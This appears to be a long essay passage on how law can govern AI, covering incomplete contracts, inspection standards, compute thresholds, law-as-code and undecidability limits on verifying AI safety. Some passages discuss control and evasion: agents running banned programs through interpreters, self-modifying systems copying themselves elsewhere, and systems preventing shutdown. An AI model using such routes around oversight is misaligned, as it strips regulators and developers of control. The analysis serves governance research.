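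Economists call private contracts incomplete because the parties, too, cannot foresee everything that might happen. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI design in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Developers often train a system with a reward, a numerical score for doing what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward to an incomplete contract between the designer and the system.

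Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. The designer never thought of vases, so the robot loses no reward by knocking it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense add many unwritten terms to an employment contract. They conclude that AI systems would need some way to supply such terms themselves, and propose this as a subject for research.

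Gaps in rules for developers therefore pose a different problem from gaps in rules for systems. When a statute doesn't specify whether a developer must test for a certain danger, the developer can ask for a clarification and a regulator can issue one. But a system that meets an unforeseen situation mid-task will usually act before any official hears of the problem, and how it fills the gap depends on its training.

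### Nursing-home inspectors in two countries

Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so they might do better to write a few broad standards and leave the details to inspectors. The usual objection is that inspectors would apply such vague language inconsistently. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) tested this objection by comparing nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States.

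In 1987 Australia adopted 31 legal standards for nursing homes after negotiations among governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups. Many were very broad. One called for a "homelike environment" and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. John and Valerie Braithwaite at first doubted that anyone could apply such standards consistently or enforce them in court.

To measure consistency, the researchers sent an experienced nurse to a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria alongside a government team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit, and each separately rated every standard as met, requiring action or requiring urgent action. On the standard for a homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before they conferred and in 94% afterwards. For a home's total score, the reliability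 coefficient, which is 1 when raters are perfectly consistent, was 0.93 before they conferred.

American inspectors had far more to check. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements. The government briefly cut these to 357, but Congress soon added many more. With state regulations included, most inspectors were responsible for over a thousand. Several studies found that they agreed with each other much less often than the Australian inspectors did. When two teams inspected 21 homes in Tennessee a day apart, the second team cited only 25% of the regulations that the first had cited, even though it found twice as many violations. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams cited 437 violations in 20 homes and agreed on just 8% of them. Agreement was highest in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams cited 58% of the violations.

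The Braithwaites and their colleagues watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. No American inspector could keep a thousand requirements in mind, and inspectors had forgotten some of them entirely. They typically noticed a problem and then searched for a regulation to cite. They might cite one, several or none, depending on how hard they searched. One team thought a kitchen's problems were too serious to deal with in the time available, so it rated every dietary requirement as met and arranged for a dietician to return two weeks later. Legislators had added detailed rules to reduce inspectors' discretion, but the long list gave inspectors more freedom to choose which rules to enforce. Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss the evidence on each, and they had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

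Part of the difference between these results comes from how the studies measured agreement. The Australian study counted all ratings, while the American figures cover only violations. Suppose that two teams check 100 rules, that each team cites ten violations, and that five of these are the same. The teams agree on 90% of the rules, but on only five of the 15 violations that either of them cited, or 33%. The Braithwaites show that the Australian raters agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones, so the Australian result is not just a product of easy cases. They also warn that the samples were small, that all the studies had flaws, and that their hypothesis "may simply not be true". Their fieldwork suggested that inspectors were seriously inconsistent between Australian states.

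Inspectors who agree with one another can also all be wrong. American regulations required inspectors to watch staff give out medicines and count the errors. They often found error rates of 10% or more, while the initial Australian visits consistently missed such problems. This is strong evidence for detailed rules, because inspectors with a specific instruction found a danger that inspectors with only a general concern for good care missed.

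Defenders of detailed rules can also point out that the two systems differed in the number of requirements as well as their precision. Perhaps the Americans disagreed because they had a thousand rules to check, in which case 31 precise rules might have worked as well as 31 broad ones. An earlier Wisconsin study supports this explanation, since teams of professionals who judged the quality of care by only 11 criteria had a reliability coefficient of 0.78.

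Precise rules have other advantages that a study of agreement cannot measure. Firms know in advance what to do, and they and the public can check whether an official has followed the law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precise rules. Diver adds that an agency with a large, scattered staff cannot supervise every inspector closely, so it has to rely partly on clear wording to control what they do.

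The Australian system also depended on an unusual degree of trust. The main interest groups had agreed to the standards, and 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on them. The Braithwaites write that where people lack such a shared commitment, broad standards lead to "unchecked domination". Such trust would be harder to build in AI, where developers and their critics disagree about how large the risks are. A record of consistent inspections also did not guarantee good care later. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reports that 45 of Bupa's 72 Australian homes failed health and safety standards, although this does not show that broad wording caused the failures.

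Most legal regimes combine regulation by goals with regulation by rules, according to a UK government paper, which found little systematic research comparing the two. For example, a regulator may set a broad goal and add a "safe harbour", a specific set of steps that it will accept as compliance.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

The first laws on frontier AI are mixed in this way, with broad duties that apply only above a precise threshold. The threshold is an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Engineers estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active at a time and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for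 each token and had 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. But a developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

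In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the order as revoked and the European threshold as in force. California's 2025 statute on frontier models also uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and it counts the compute a developer uses to modify a model after the original training.

The number of cases on each side of the threshold helps to explain why the threshold is precise and the duties above it are broad. Many developers train models, and all of them need to know whether the law applies to them. A precise threshold lets them find out easily. Far fewer cases lie above it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. With so few cases, and so little agreement on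 what makes a model dangerous, broad duties are reasonable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as a trigger because officials can measure it objectively and can intervene before a dangerous model exists.

But compute, like a pilot's age, is easy to establish and only loosely related to the danger. The threshold is over-inclusive when a developer uses a lot of compute to train a harmless model, and under-inclusive when an efficient developer produces a powerful model with less. DeepSeek-V3 is an example of the second error. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes it as near the state of the art in August 2025, yet its training took less than a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

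The threshold also excludes inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* argues that a capability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴, well below the European threshold. Neither the AI Act nor the revoked American order attached any duty to inference.

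Developers can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation) or by dividing the work among several training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions both, and finds that no existing legal regime has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. An AI regulator therefore mostly has to accept the developer's figure, unlike a crib inspector, who can measure a gap.

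Experts also disagree widely about the right number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would prohibit training above a specified threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. *An International Agreement* proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring from 10²² FLOP, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips can perform in about a week. Others want to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, which will help as training methods improve, but it still needs a basis for choosing a new one.

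A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely than one based on training compute, and *An International Agreement* would prefer one in principle. But the law would then have to define a dangerous capability. Developers and regulators would dispute what a general definition meant, while a list of particular tests would miss any danger the tests did not cover. The developer would also have to train the model before anyone could test it, whereas it can estimate the compute before training starts.

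## In what ways is a law like a computer program?

Laws and computer programs are similar in most respects. Coupette, Hartung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Law Smells* that lawyers and programmers both write commands to control behaviour, work in large groups spread over many places and years, and use abstractions to deal with problems they do not yet fully understand. Laws and programs are also both full of conditions, exceptions and links between their parts. One difference is that a legislature can leave a word such as "vehicle" vague because an official will later decide whether it covers a toy car, whereas a programmer writing the same rule has to decide beforehand what counts as a vehicle.

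In *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, Genesereth (2021) calls legislation "social programming" and the work of courts "legal debugging". If the comparison is sound, the methods programmers use to keep large programs organized should also work on statutes.

### Law smells

Programmers call a surface sign of a deeper fault a "code smell". One example is a calculation copied into six places, where a programmer who corrects one copy may forget the other five. The usual remedy is refactoring, or reorganising a program without changing what it does. Coupette and colleagues searched the US Code from 1998 to 2019 for equivalent "law smells".

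One of these is ambiguous syntax. Their software flags passages in which "and" and "or" occur within fifty characters of each other, because readers often cannot tell which words each of them joins. It flagged a sentence about an agency's power to make rules on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in mortgage lending, including those involving "loan modification and foreclosure rescue services". Coupette and colleagues add brackets, as a programmer would, to get (unfair or deceptive) (acts or practices) involving (loan modification and foreclosure rescue services), which they say is "probably" the intended grouping. Even with the brackets, it is unclear whether a practice must involve both kinds of service or just one.

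The researchers then drew 100 flagged passages at random and found that grammar alone did not settle the grouping in 38 of them. The other 62 were false alarms, so the method can help a lawyer find suspicious passages, but the lawyer still has to check them.

Repetition is easier to fix. The title on domestic security repeats one 21-word description of certain information 26 times. Congress could define a short term once and use it in place of the description. Coupette and colleagues estimate that removing repetition could shorten most titles by at most 15% to 25%. The longest section they found in the Code, on Medicare's payments to hospitals, would fill about a hundred printed pages, mainly because it describes calculations in words. They suggest moving such calculations into official computer code that both specifies and performs them.

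### Regulatory debt

Programs also deteriorate when nobody has time to tidy them. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham explained to his boss why his team kept rewriting code. They worked on financial software, so he compared the problem to a debt. A team that takes shortcuts can release a product sooner, but each later feature takes more work to add, until the team has to stop and rebuild.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the idea to American technology law. They say regulatory debt accumulates when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to new technologies. For example, an advisory committee proposed general principles for handling personal data in 1973, including a ban on secret databases. Congress enacted the principles the next year, but only for federal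 agencies. In 1988 it protected video rental records, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to "refactor" this patchwork and create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection.

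Their examples are good evidence of gaps in the law, but weaker evidence that the problem compounds, which would require showing that earlier patches made later laws harder to write. "Refactor" is also the wrong word for their proposal, because refactoring leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, and a new agency would impose duties that firms do not have now. The term makes the political choice of whether to impose those duties sound like maintenance.

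### Writing law as code

Some officials and researchers want to write the law itself in a form that computers can process, an approach supporters call Rules as Code. Laurence Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, arranges such projects by how much they could change the law. At the low end, drafters label parts of an ordinary legal text to make it easier to search, or use software to test a draft. Further along, governments publish coded rules for firms to build into their own systems, or use such rules to deliver public services. At the far end, a legislature enacts code as the law, and computers enforce it automatically. Diver notes that the vast majority of projects do not aim for this.

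Tax software already runs a good deal of law as code. Genesereth gives the example of TurboTax, which millions of Americans use to prepare their returns. The computer scientists Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed a programming language, Catala, for statutes of this kind. In *Programming Languages and Law*, Grimmelmann (2022) says such work aims both to get the same results as the tax code and to reproduce it "section by section, clause by clause".

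Statutes typically state a general rule and then add exceptions, and Catala copies this structure. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give its basic expression as

(e₁, …, eₙ | j := c),

where j is the condition of the general rule, c is its result, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies, it returns c when j is true and nothing when j is false.

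Suppose a statute provides: "A family with two or more children receives €100 a month. However, a family with a child over 14 receives €120, and a family living overseas receives €80." A coder who translates this word for word gets the following results.

| Family | Result |
|---|---|
| Children aged 5 and 8, living in mainland France | €100 |
| Children aged 8 and 15, living in mainland France | €120 |
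| Children aged 8 and 15, living overseas | Conflict |
| One child aged 8, living in mainland France | Nothing |
| One child aged 15, living in mainland France | €120 |

The conflict in the third row is useful because it shows the coder that the statute gives two answers and that someone with authority has to choose. The last row is more troublesome. Catala checks the exceptions first, so a family with a single teenager receives €120, although the general rule covers only families with two or more children. Most readers would probably take "however" to adjust the amount for families that already qualify. A coder who agrees has to add "two or more children" to the exception, while a coder who thinks the legislature wanted to help every family with a teenager can leave the exception as it is. Either way, the coder has interpreted the statute, and no error message prompts the choice because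 €120 looks like an ordinary answer.

Having to face such questions can be valuable in itself. According to Heydari and Leowald, work with Catala exposed a bug in the software that France's family benefits office used. The software departed from the legislature's intent on fine distinctions that nobody had noticed until researchers formalised the rules.

Vague words cause a different difficulty. Merigoux (2023), in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, argues that coders must either simplify the law, which makes the program less useful, or keep adding more of real legal practice until nobody can run or maintain the program. Marek Sergot and colleagues simplified when they coded a statute in 1986. They assumed that every vague concept applied and had the program give qualified answers.

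Coding legislation is also slow. An experienced coder reportedly manages four or five pages a day. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 190 years to code the 106 million words of American federal statutes and regulations. But a government could afford to hire 190 coders for a year, so the labour is a smaller obstacle than having to choose what the law means.

### Formal verification and computational law

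Heydari and Leowald propose that a language model translate statutes and precedents into an extended version of Catala. A separate program, the verifier, checks the translation and returns any errors to the model, which tries again. They take the idea from mathematics, where language models already propose steps in a proof and a proof checker accepts or rejects each one. They promise "provable correctness" for calculations such as deadlines and taxes, but for questions that depend on open texture, they promise only that the argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the last, even if people disagree about the premises.

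Even the stronger promise starts from the coded rules rather than the statute. If a model translated the family benefit word for word, the verifier could prove that a family with one teenager receives €120. Heydari and Leowald reply that the verifier checks the translation too. But the checks they describe look for category errors, conflicts and inputs without a defined output, so they would catch the third family in the table and miss the fifth. They also cite a test on French tax law in which 88.8% of the Catala code written by GPT-4.1 was syntactically valid, which is encouraging, though code with valid syntax can still state the wrong law.

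In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) wants people to write laws that AI systems can execute directly, so that nobody has to rely on a system to interpret English correctly. To show that ambiguity in English can be expensive, he cites a Maine dairy that paid its drivers $5 million after a missing comma in the state's overtime statute decided an appeal.

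Wiles's approach expresses each rule as a pair, with conditions as the input and an obligation or permission as the output. Even a trivial rule becomes very complicated. One of his examples requires everyone who is blond or is not wearing a tie to leave the room. The full translation uses eight variables and treats wearing a tie, not wearing one, being blond and leaving as separate objects. It also places a person's lack of a tie and their leaving at the same moment, so it specifies how soon the person must go, which the English sentence does not. Wiles admits that no lawyer will ever write such a formula.

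He therefore asked the language model GPT-4 to translate four English statements. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. Two imposed duties on the wrong people, and one used the wrong geometry to check compliance. The sample is small and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the error rate doesn't show how well current models would do. But nothing flagged the errors, just as nothing flagged the payment to the fifth family, and people may be less likely to check for errors when a better model makes fewer of them.

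Wiles also describes a robotic guard dog whose operating code includes the terms of a contract, so that its owner can trace an action back to a rule. The rule applies to the robot rather than its developer. This traceability makes oversight easier, but a rule about intruders still depends on the robot recognising an intruder.

### Experiments with human coders

People also disagree when they translate law into code. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment on speed limits, which seem as easy to code as any law. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Working separately, each programmer wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading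 above the limit.

Suppose the sensor takes one reading per second and the car exceeds the limit for two separate one-minute stretches. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 120 tickets, one that treats each continuous stretch as an offence issues two, and one that allows a margin of five miles per hour might issue none. The speed limit does not determine which program is right. Legislators had no need to define a single offence so finely, because a police officer with a speed gun cannot monitor a car continuously.

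None of the 52 programmers had legal training, so lawyers might have agreed more often. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately coded four sections of the country's Copyright Act that let people use protected works for purposes such as research, parody and news reporting. On average, their code was 4.27% similar. They then met for two hours to agree on the key terms, and separately coded three other sections. This time their code was 57.64% similar.

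Agreeing on terms in advance therefore seems to help a great deal. But the experiment had only three participants, and the sections differed between weeks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the meeting. Some of the first week's disagreement may also have been over names rather than meanings. Even in the second week, the participants interpreted the statute differently in several places. Coders who agree with each other can also all be wrong, like the nursing-home inspectors.

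In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) examined whether code written from a statute was right. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US bankruptcy statute and asked each to build a tool that would tell ordinary users how the law applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages and drafts of the code.

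Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it was, even when the team included a law student. The participants did not notice these errors. Escher and colleagues attribute many of them to differences in training, since the computer scientists looked for fixed rules to follow while the law students expected to weigh circumstances. The study had only a few teams of students, so experienced professionals with more time might do better. But many real projects also have short deadlines and staff without training in both fields. The result weakens the common advice to prevent such mistakes by adding a lawyer to the team.

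### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government made an error of this kind on a national scale. Its automated system, Robodebt, compared welfare recipients' records with tax data, and the government demanded repayment from people the system identified as overpaid. Under the law, a person's benefit depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax data gave income for a whole year. The system often divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for each period.

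Suppose that a woman has no income for the first half of the year and correctly claims benefits. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and earns $26,000 by the end of the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over the full year. The system therefore counts $1,000 of income in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and calculates a debt that she does not owe.

The government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts in this way and later settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion. The software followed its instructions, but they did not match the law. Misunderstanding between lawyers and programmers explains only part of this mismatch. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that blamed the design on officials' wish to be tough on welfare and cut spending. They also write that developers could have followed the standards that lawyers and state officials had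 presented.

An official who misread the statute could also have calculated false debts, but only one file at a time, and a colleague might have noticed. Automation let the government repeat the same mistake across the country before a court could correct it.

### Where the likeness fails

A computer executes a program as written, including its mistakes, whereas a statute takes effect only through people, who interpret it, make exceptions, argue about it and sometimes repair it. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, considers this the essential difference. Normally a legislature enacts a law, officials apply it, and an independent court has the last word on its meaning. Code combines these steps "into one stroke". For example, a programmer who decides that every sensor reading is an offence has decided every driver's case before any driver can object.

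Lawmakers could let people appeal against the program's decisions as unreasonable. Hildebrandt agrees that they would need to, but points out that this brings back the vagueness the code was supposed to remove. She thinks vagueness is also useful, because a citizen can challenge an official's reading of a text only if the text allows more than one. Laurence Diver similarly writes that the openness of legal language is part of what makes it law, rather than a bug to fix.

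Automatic enforcement can also change a law's effect while its wording stays the same. Police officers catch only a small fraction of speeding drivers and usually overlook a few miles per hour. They may let off a man who is driving his pregnant wife to hospital. Legislators set the fines while officers were enforcing the law this way. In the speed limit experiment, the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set correctly, so a program that punished every reading above the limit would fine drivers who were trying to obey.

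Contradictions also affect laws and programs differently. Catala stops when two exceptions apply to the same family. The errors in the 1926 US Code did not stop the American government from working, because the original acts still prevailed.

Human discretion also has drawbacks. The American nursing-home inspectors used theirs to ignore rules they had forgotten, and a citizen who cannot afford a lawyer gains little from a statute that is open to argument. A program at least treats identical inputs identically, and anyone with access to its code can examine the rule it applies. Hildebrandt's criticism is therefore strongest against code that enforces itself, and much weaker against software that helps drafters find contradictions or gives people advice they are free to reject.

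Genesereth accepts that coded law will be wrong in some cases but defends it. He compares it to Newton's mechanics, which physicists know to be false but people still rely on for nearly everything. He argues that courts can deal with the remaining cases. This is a reasonable defence for tax software, but it assumes that someone recognises the cases where the approximation fails, and the teams that coded the bankruptcy statute did not recognise them.

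Merigoux helped create Catala, but he objects to Rules as Code on constitutional grounds. Its supporters want legislative drafters, officials, programmers and the people affected by a law to write the text and the code together. He asks what happens when these groups' interests conflict. Separate institutions are slower, but they keep the people who make a law from also controlling how it applies, and they give opponents a place to bargain.

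### How far case law can settle open terms

Heydari and Leowald reply, more optimistically, that courts gradually remove the vagueness that makes law hard to code. They rely on the philosopher John Horty, who holds that precedents rank the reasons for and against applying a word. Suppose a court must decide whether a moped is a vehicle under the rule that bans vehicles from the park. The court decides that it is, because a moped is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and this outweighs the fact that people ride it for fun.

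The decision binds later courts. A motorised scooter that poses the same danger must also count as a vehicle, but a child's tricycle must not, because the reason for the ban doesn't apply to it. No court has yet weighed the need to respond to an emergency, so the next court can decide either way about an ambulance, and its decision adds to the ranking. As decisions accumulate, fewer cases remain open and coders can include more of the law in their programs.

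This is plausible for subjects such as traffic and tax, which produce a steady supply of disputes. But a coder must still judge whether a particular scooter poses "the same danger" as the moped, and cannot start until the courts have decided some cases. As Kaplow observed of legal standards in general, courts learn mainly about the few disputes that reach them. A new technology will also tend to raise reasons that no court has weighed, so its first cases will be more like the ambulance than the scooter.

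## Can a body of rules match the complexity of an AI model?

Even if courts and coders settled the meaning of every unclear term in the law, the rules might still be too simple for the system they govern. The loosest version of this objection compares the size of the law with the size of a model. Stricter versions rely on theorems about control and computation.

### Comparing sizes

English text averages about 1.3 tokens a word, so the 106 million words of American federal statutes and regulations come to about 138 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's training data is about 107,000 times as large, at 14.8 trillion tokens. The reader who needed three and a half years for the federal codes would need almost 380,000 years for the training data. The model uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, or about 270 parameters for every token of federal law.

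These ratios are weak evidence about whether rules can control the model. An algorithm adjusted the model's parameters using the training data, and most of that text has nothing to do with anything dangerous. Parameters also differ from the sections of a statute, which legislators write to say what they want. Congress can repeal a section of the US Code and know roughly which conduct becomes legal, but an engineer who changes one parameter will usually notice no difference, because each of the model's behaviours depends on a great many parameters.

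A rule doesn't have to describe the thing it governs. A speed limit is far simpler than the brain of the driver it governs, and the one-inch limit on gaps in mesh-sided cribs works without describing how infants move. A drafter only needs to describe the outcome the rule should prevent, and an inspector needs a way to detect it.

Nobody can oversee a model by reading its parameters, because reading 37 billion of them at one per second, without a break, would take more than 1,100 years.

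### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations, gave a more careful version of the objection in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby used "regulator" to mean anything that responds to disturbances to limit their effects, such as a thermostat. His law of requisite variety is that a regulator with few responses can't reduce a large variety of disturbances to a small variety of outcomes.

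Suppose a machine can develop four faults, a mechanic has two remedies, and each remedy leads to a different result for each fault. Each remedy can then restore normal running after only one fault. At least two faults must end in some other result, so the mechanic can't reduce the results to fewer than two kinds. By the same reasoning, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R kinds of outcome. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, a regulator can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than 100 kinds.

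Ashby's law does not necessarily rule out control of a general-purpose AI model, even though the model can do many more kinds of things than an agency has responses. Ashby's calculation assumes that the same response leads to a different result for each disturbance, but many safety measures are designed to give the same result whatever the disturbance. Cutting the power stops a machine whatever its fault was, and the rigid barrier in a mesh-sided crib keeps a child out of the gap however the child rolls. With a measure like these, one response can deal with all 1,000 disturbances.

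A regulator can stop at the 100 remaining kinds of outcome if they are all harmless. It can also cut the number of disturbances by restricting what firms build. If it approves only designs subject to 50 of the 1,000 disturbances, the minimum falls from 100 kinds of outcome to five. A broad legal standard, such as a duty to mitigate serious risks, makes the firm's own engineers look for responses that no official has thought of.

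Ashby's law is still a partial objection to relying on blunt measures such as cutting the power. A hospital can't switch off its systems at every fault, so it needs finer responses and people who know when to use them. Cutting the power also works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system can't prevent the shutdown. A system that can plan might seek out situations officials have no response to.

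### Rice's theorem

Officials could do without a large set of responses if they had a procedure that examined any AI system in advance and reported whether it would do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no such procedure can exist. Their article, which a journal published in 2021, relies on Alan Turing's work of 1936. Turing showed that no method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof then has five steps:

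1. Suppose that a checker exists which can take any program and input and always report correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, isolated from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do the harm. If T runs forever, it never gets that far.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
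5. Turing proved that no method can reveal this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

The same limit applies to questions other than harm. By Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no method can answer any non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of asking whether a program adds one to a number, which no method can determine for every program.

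Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are built. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that we can decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, but that such checks don't establish safety, because safety is a matter of behaviour. But regulators often use a design feature as a proxy for the behaviour they care about, as the AI Act does with training compute. The theorem doesn't prevent such rules, although they will be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

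### Proving that one program is safe

Roman Yampolskiy, who is himself pessimistic about controlling AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues holds only for arbitrary programs. A question is undecidable when no single method answers it correctly in every case, but people may still be able to answer it in a particular case. For example, anyone can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

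One of the article's examples illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is a very simple machine that, among machines of the same size, writes the most symbols on a tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known machine with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unsolved. They presented this as a sign of how hard it would be to check a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining five-state machines and proved that the best known one was the busy beaver for its size, but the general problem remains undecidable.

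Engineers have also proved that some useful programs meet their specifications. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program has only about 8,700 lines of code, so the result is still far from a proof about a large neural network.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as its input. They think a program restricted enough to verify couldn't solve problems such as epidemics and poverty.

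Their point about the language is weak, because programmers wrote most of seL4 in C, which is normally counted as Turing-complete too. Verification concerns the program somebody wrote, not every program the language allows. Their point about the world is much stronger. To prove that a system will do no harm, an engineer needs a mathematical description of its surroundings and of harm. Engineers can describe a runway well enough to verify that a neural network steering an aircraft along it follows formally stated rules and returns to its course after a deviation. They have no comparable description of a city street, so to check a self-driving car they may have to trust one AI model's account of the street to verify another model.

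A legislature could still demand proof despite Rice's theorem. It could, for example, hold self-driving cars to the standard that is possible for aircraft on runways, though this would in effect ban the cars until verification improved a great deal. The developer would have to find the proof, and the regulator would only have to check it, which a computer can do if the proof is formal. A computer can't judge whether the specification covers the harms that matter, so officials would have to do that themselves.

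*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. Since nobody can check an arbitrary model after the fact, the paper proposes that developers choose architectures that guarantee the desired behaviour from the start. It also proposes requiring every model to stop after a finite number of steps. That requirement makes a system easier to analyse, but it is not enough for safety, because a system can cause harm before it stops.

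### Agents that write and run programs

Many current AI systems are agents that can write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend the undecidability results to these systems. They assume people have agreed that some program is dangerous, and ask whether anyone can stop an agent from running that program or an equivalent one.

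A list of banned programs won't work, because there are endless ways to rewrite a program without changing what it does. A list of approved tools fails if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An agent can then give the interpreter a dangerous program as data, using only approved tools. More generally, Franco and Gershenson prove that no automatic filter can block every equivalent of the dangerous program and nothing else.

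In legal terms, any such filter must be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, but a regulator can choose between these errors. A filter that blocks everything lets no dangerous program through but is useless. A regulator could look for a less drastic filter that also errs only by blocking safe programs. Similarly, Franco and Gershenson show that any certification method that never certifies a dangerous agent must also refuse some safe ones.

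How much this matters depends on which safe agents the method refuses. In one proof, the agent repeatedly simulates the certification method on a description of itself and runs the dangerous program if the simulation certifies it. Since the method never certifies it, the agent remains harmless. Society would lose nothing by refusing to license such an agent. The theorem guarantees that a cautious method will reject some safe agents, but it doesn't establish how many of them are useful.

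Real agents also have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable if these limits also apply to the programs that count as dangerous. The checker can simulate the agent until the agent stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it would only repeat itself. However, the number of possible states can be enormous. If an agent's working text holds 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. No computer could work through more than a tiny fraction of them.

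This limit applies to the worst case, which a developer can avoid by giving an agent fewer powers. An agent whose only tool is a calculator is much easier to check than one with a code interpreter and an internet connection. The article's result on groups is harder for regulators to handle. Agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so an agency that approves them one at a time could miss the danger.

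### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita makes the most pessimistic case. He accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, but he proves that no algorithm can determine in general, from a system's present safety, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. In his view, only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Having a second AI system supervise the first wouldn't solve the problem, because the second would need to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. He rejects the proposal by Melo and colleagues because a guarantee for one finite design doesn't carry over to the next.

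This is an argument against permanent licences. An agency could treat every modified version as a new product and forbid a system to modify itself without new approval. That would slow improvements, and it would work only if someone could verify each version in a reasonable time. It would also be difficult to enforce against an agent that can run code on other computers, where it might start a modified copy of itself. The proof shows why a developer couldn't replace such a rule with a single certificate issued in advance, though it doesn't show that the rule must fail.

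### Computational irreducibility

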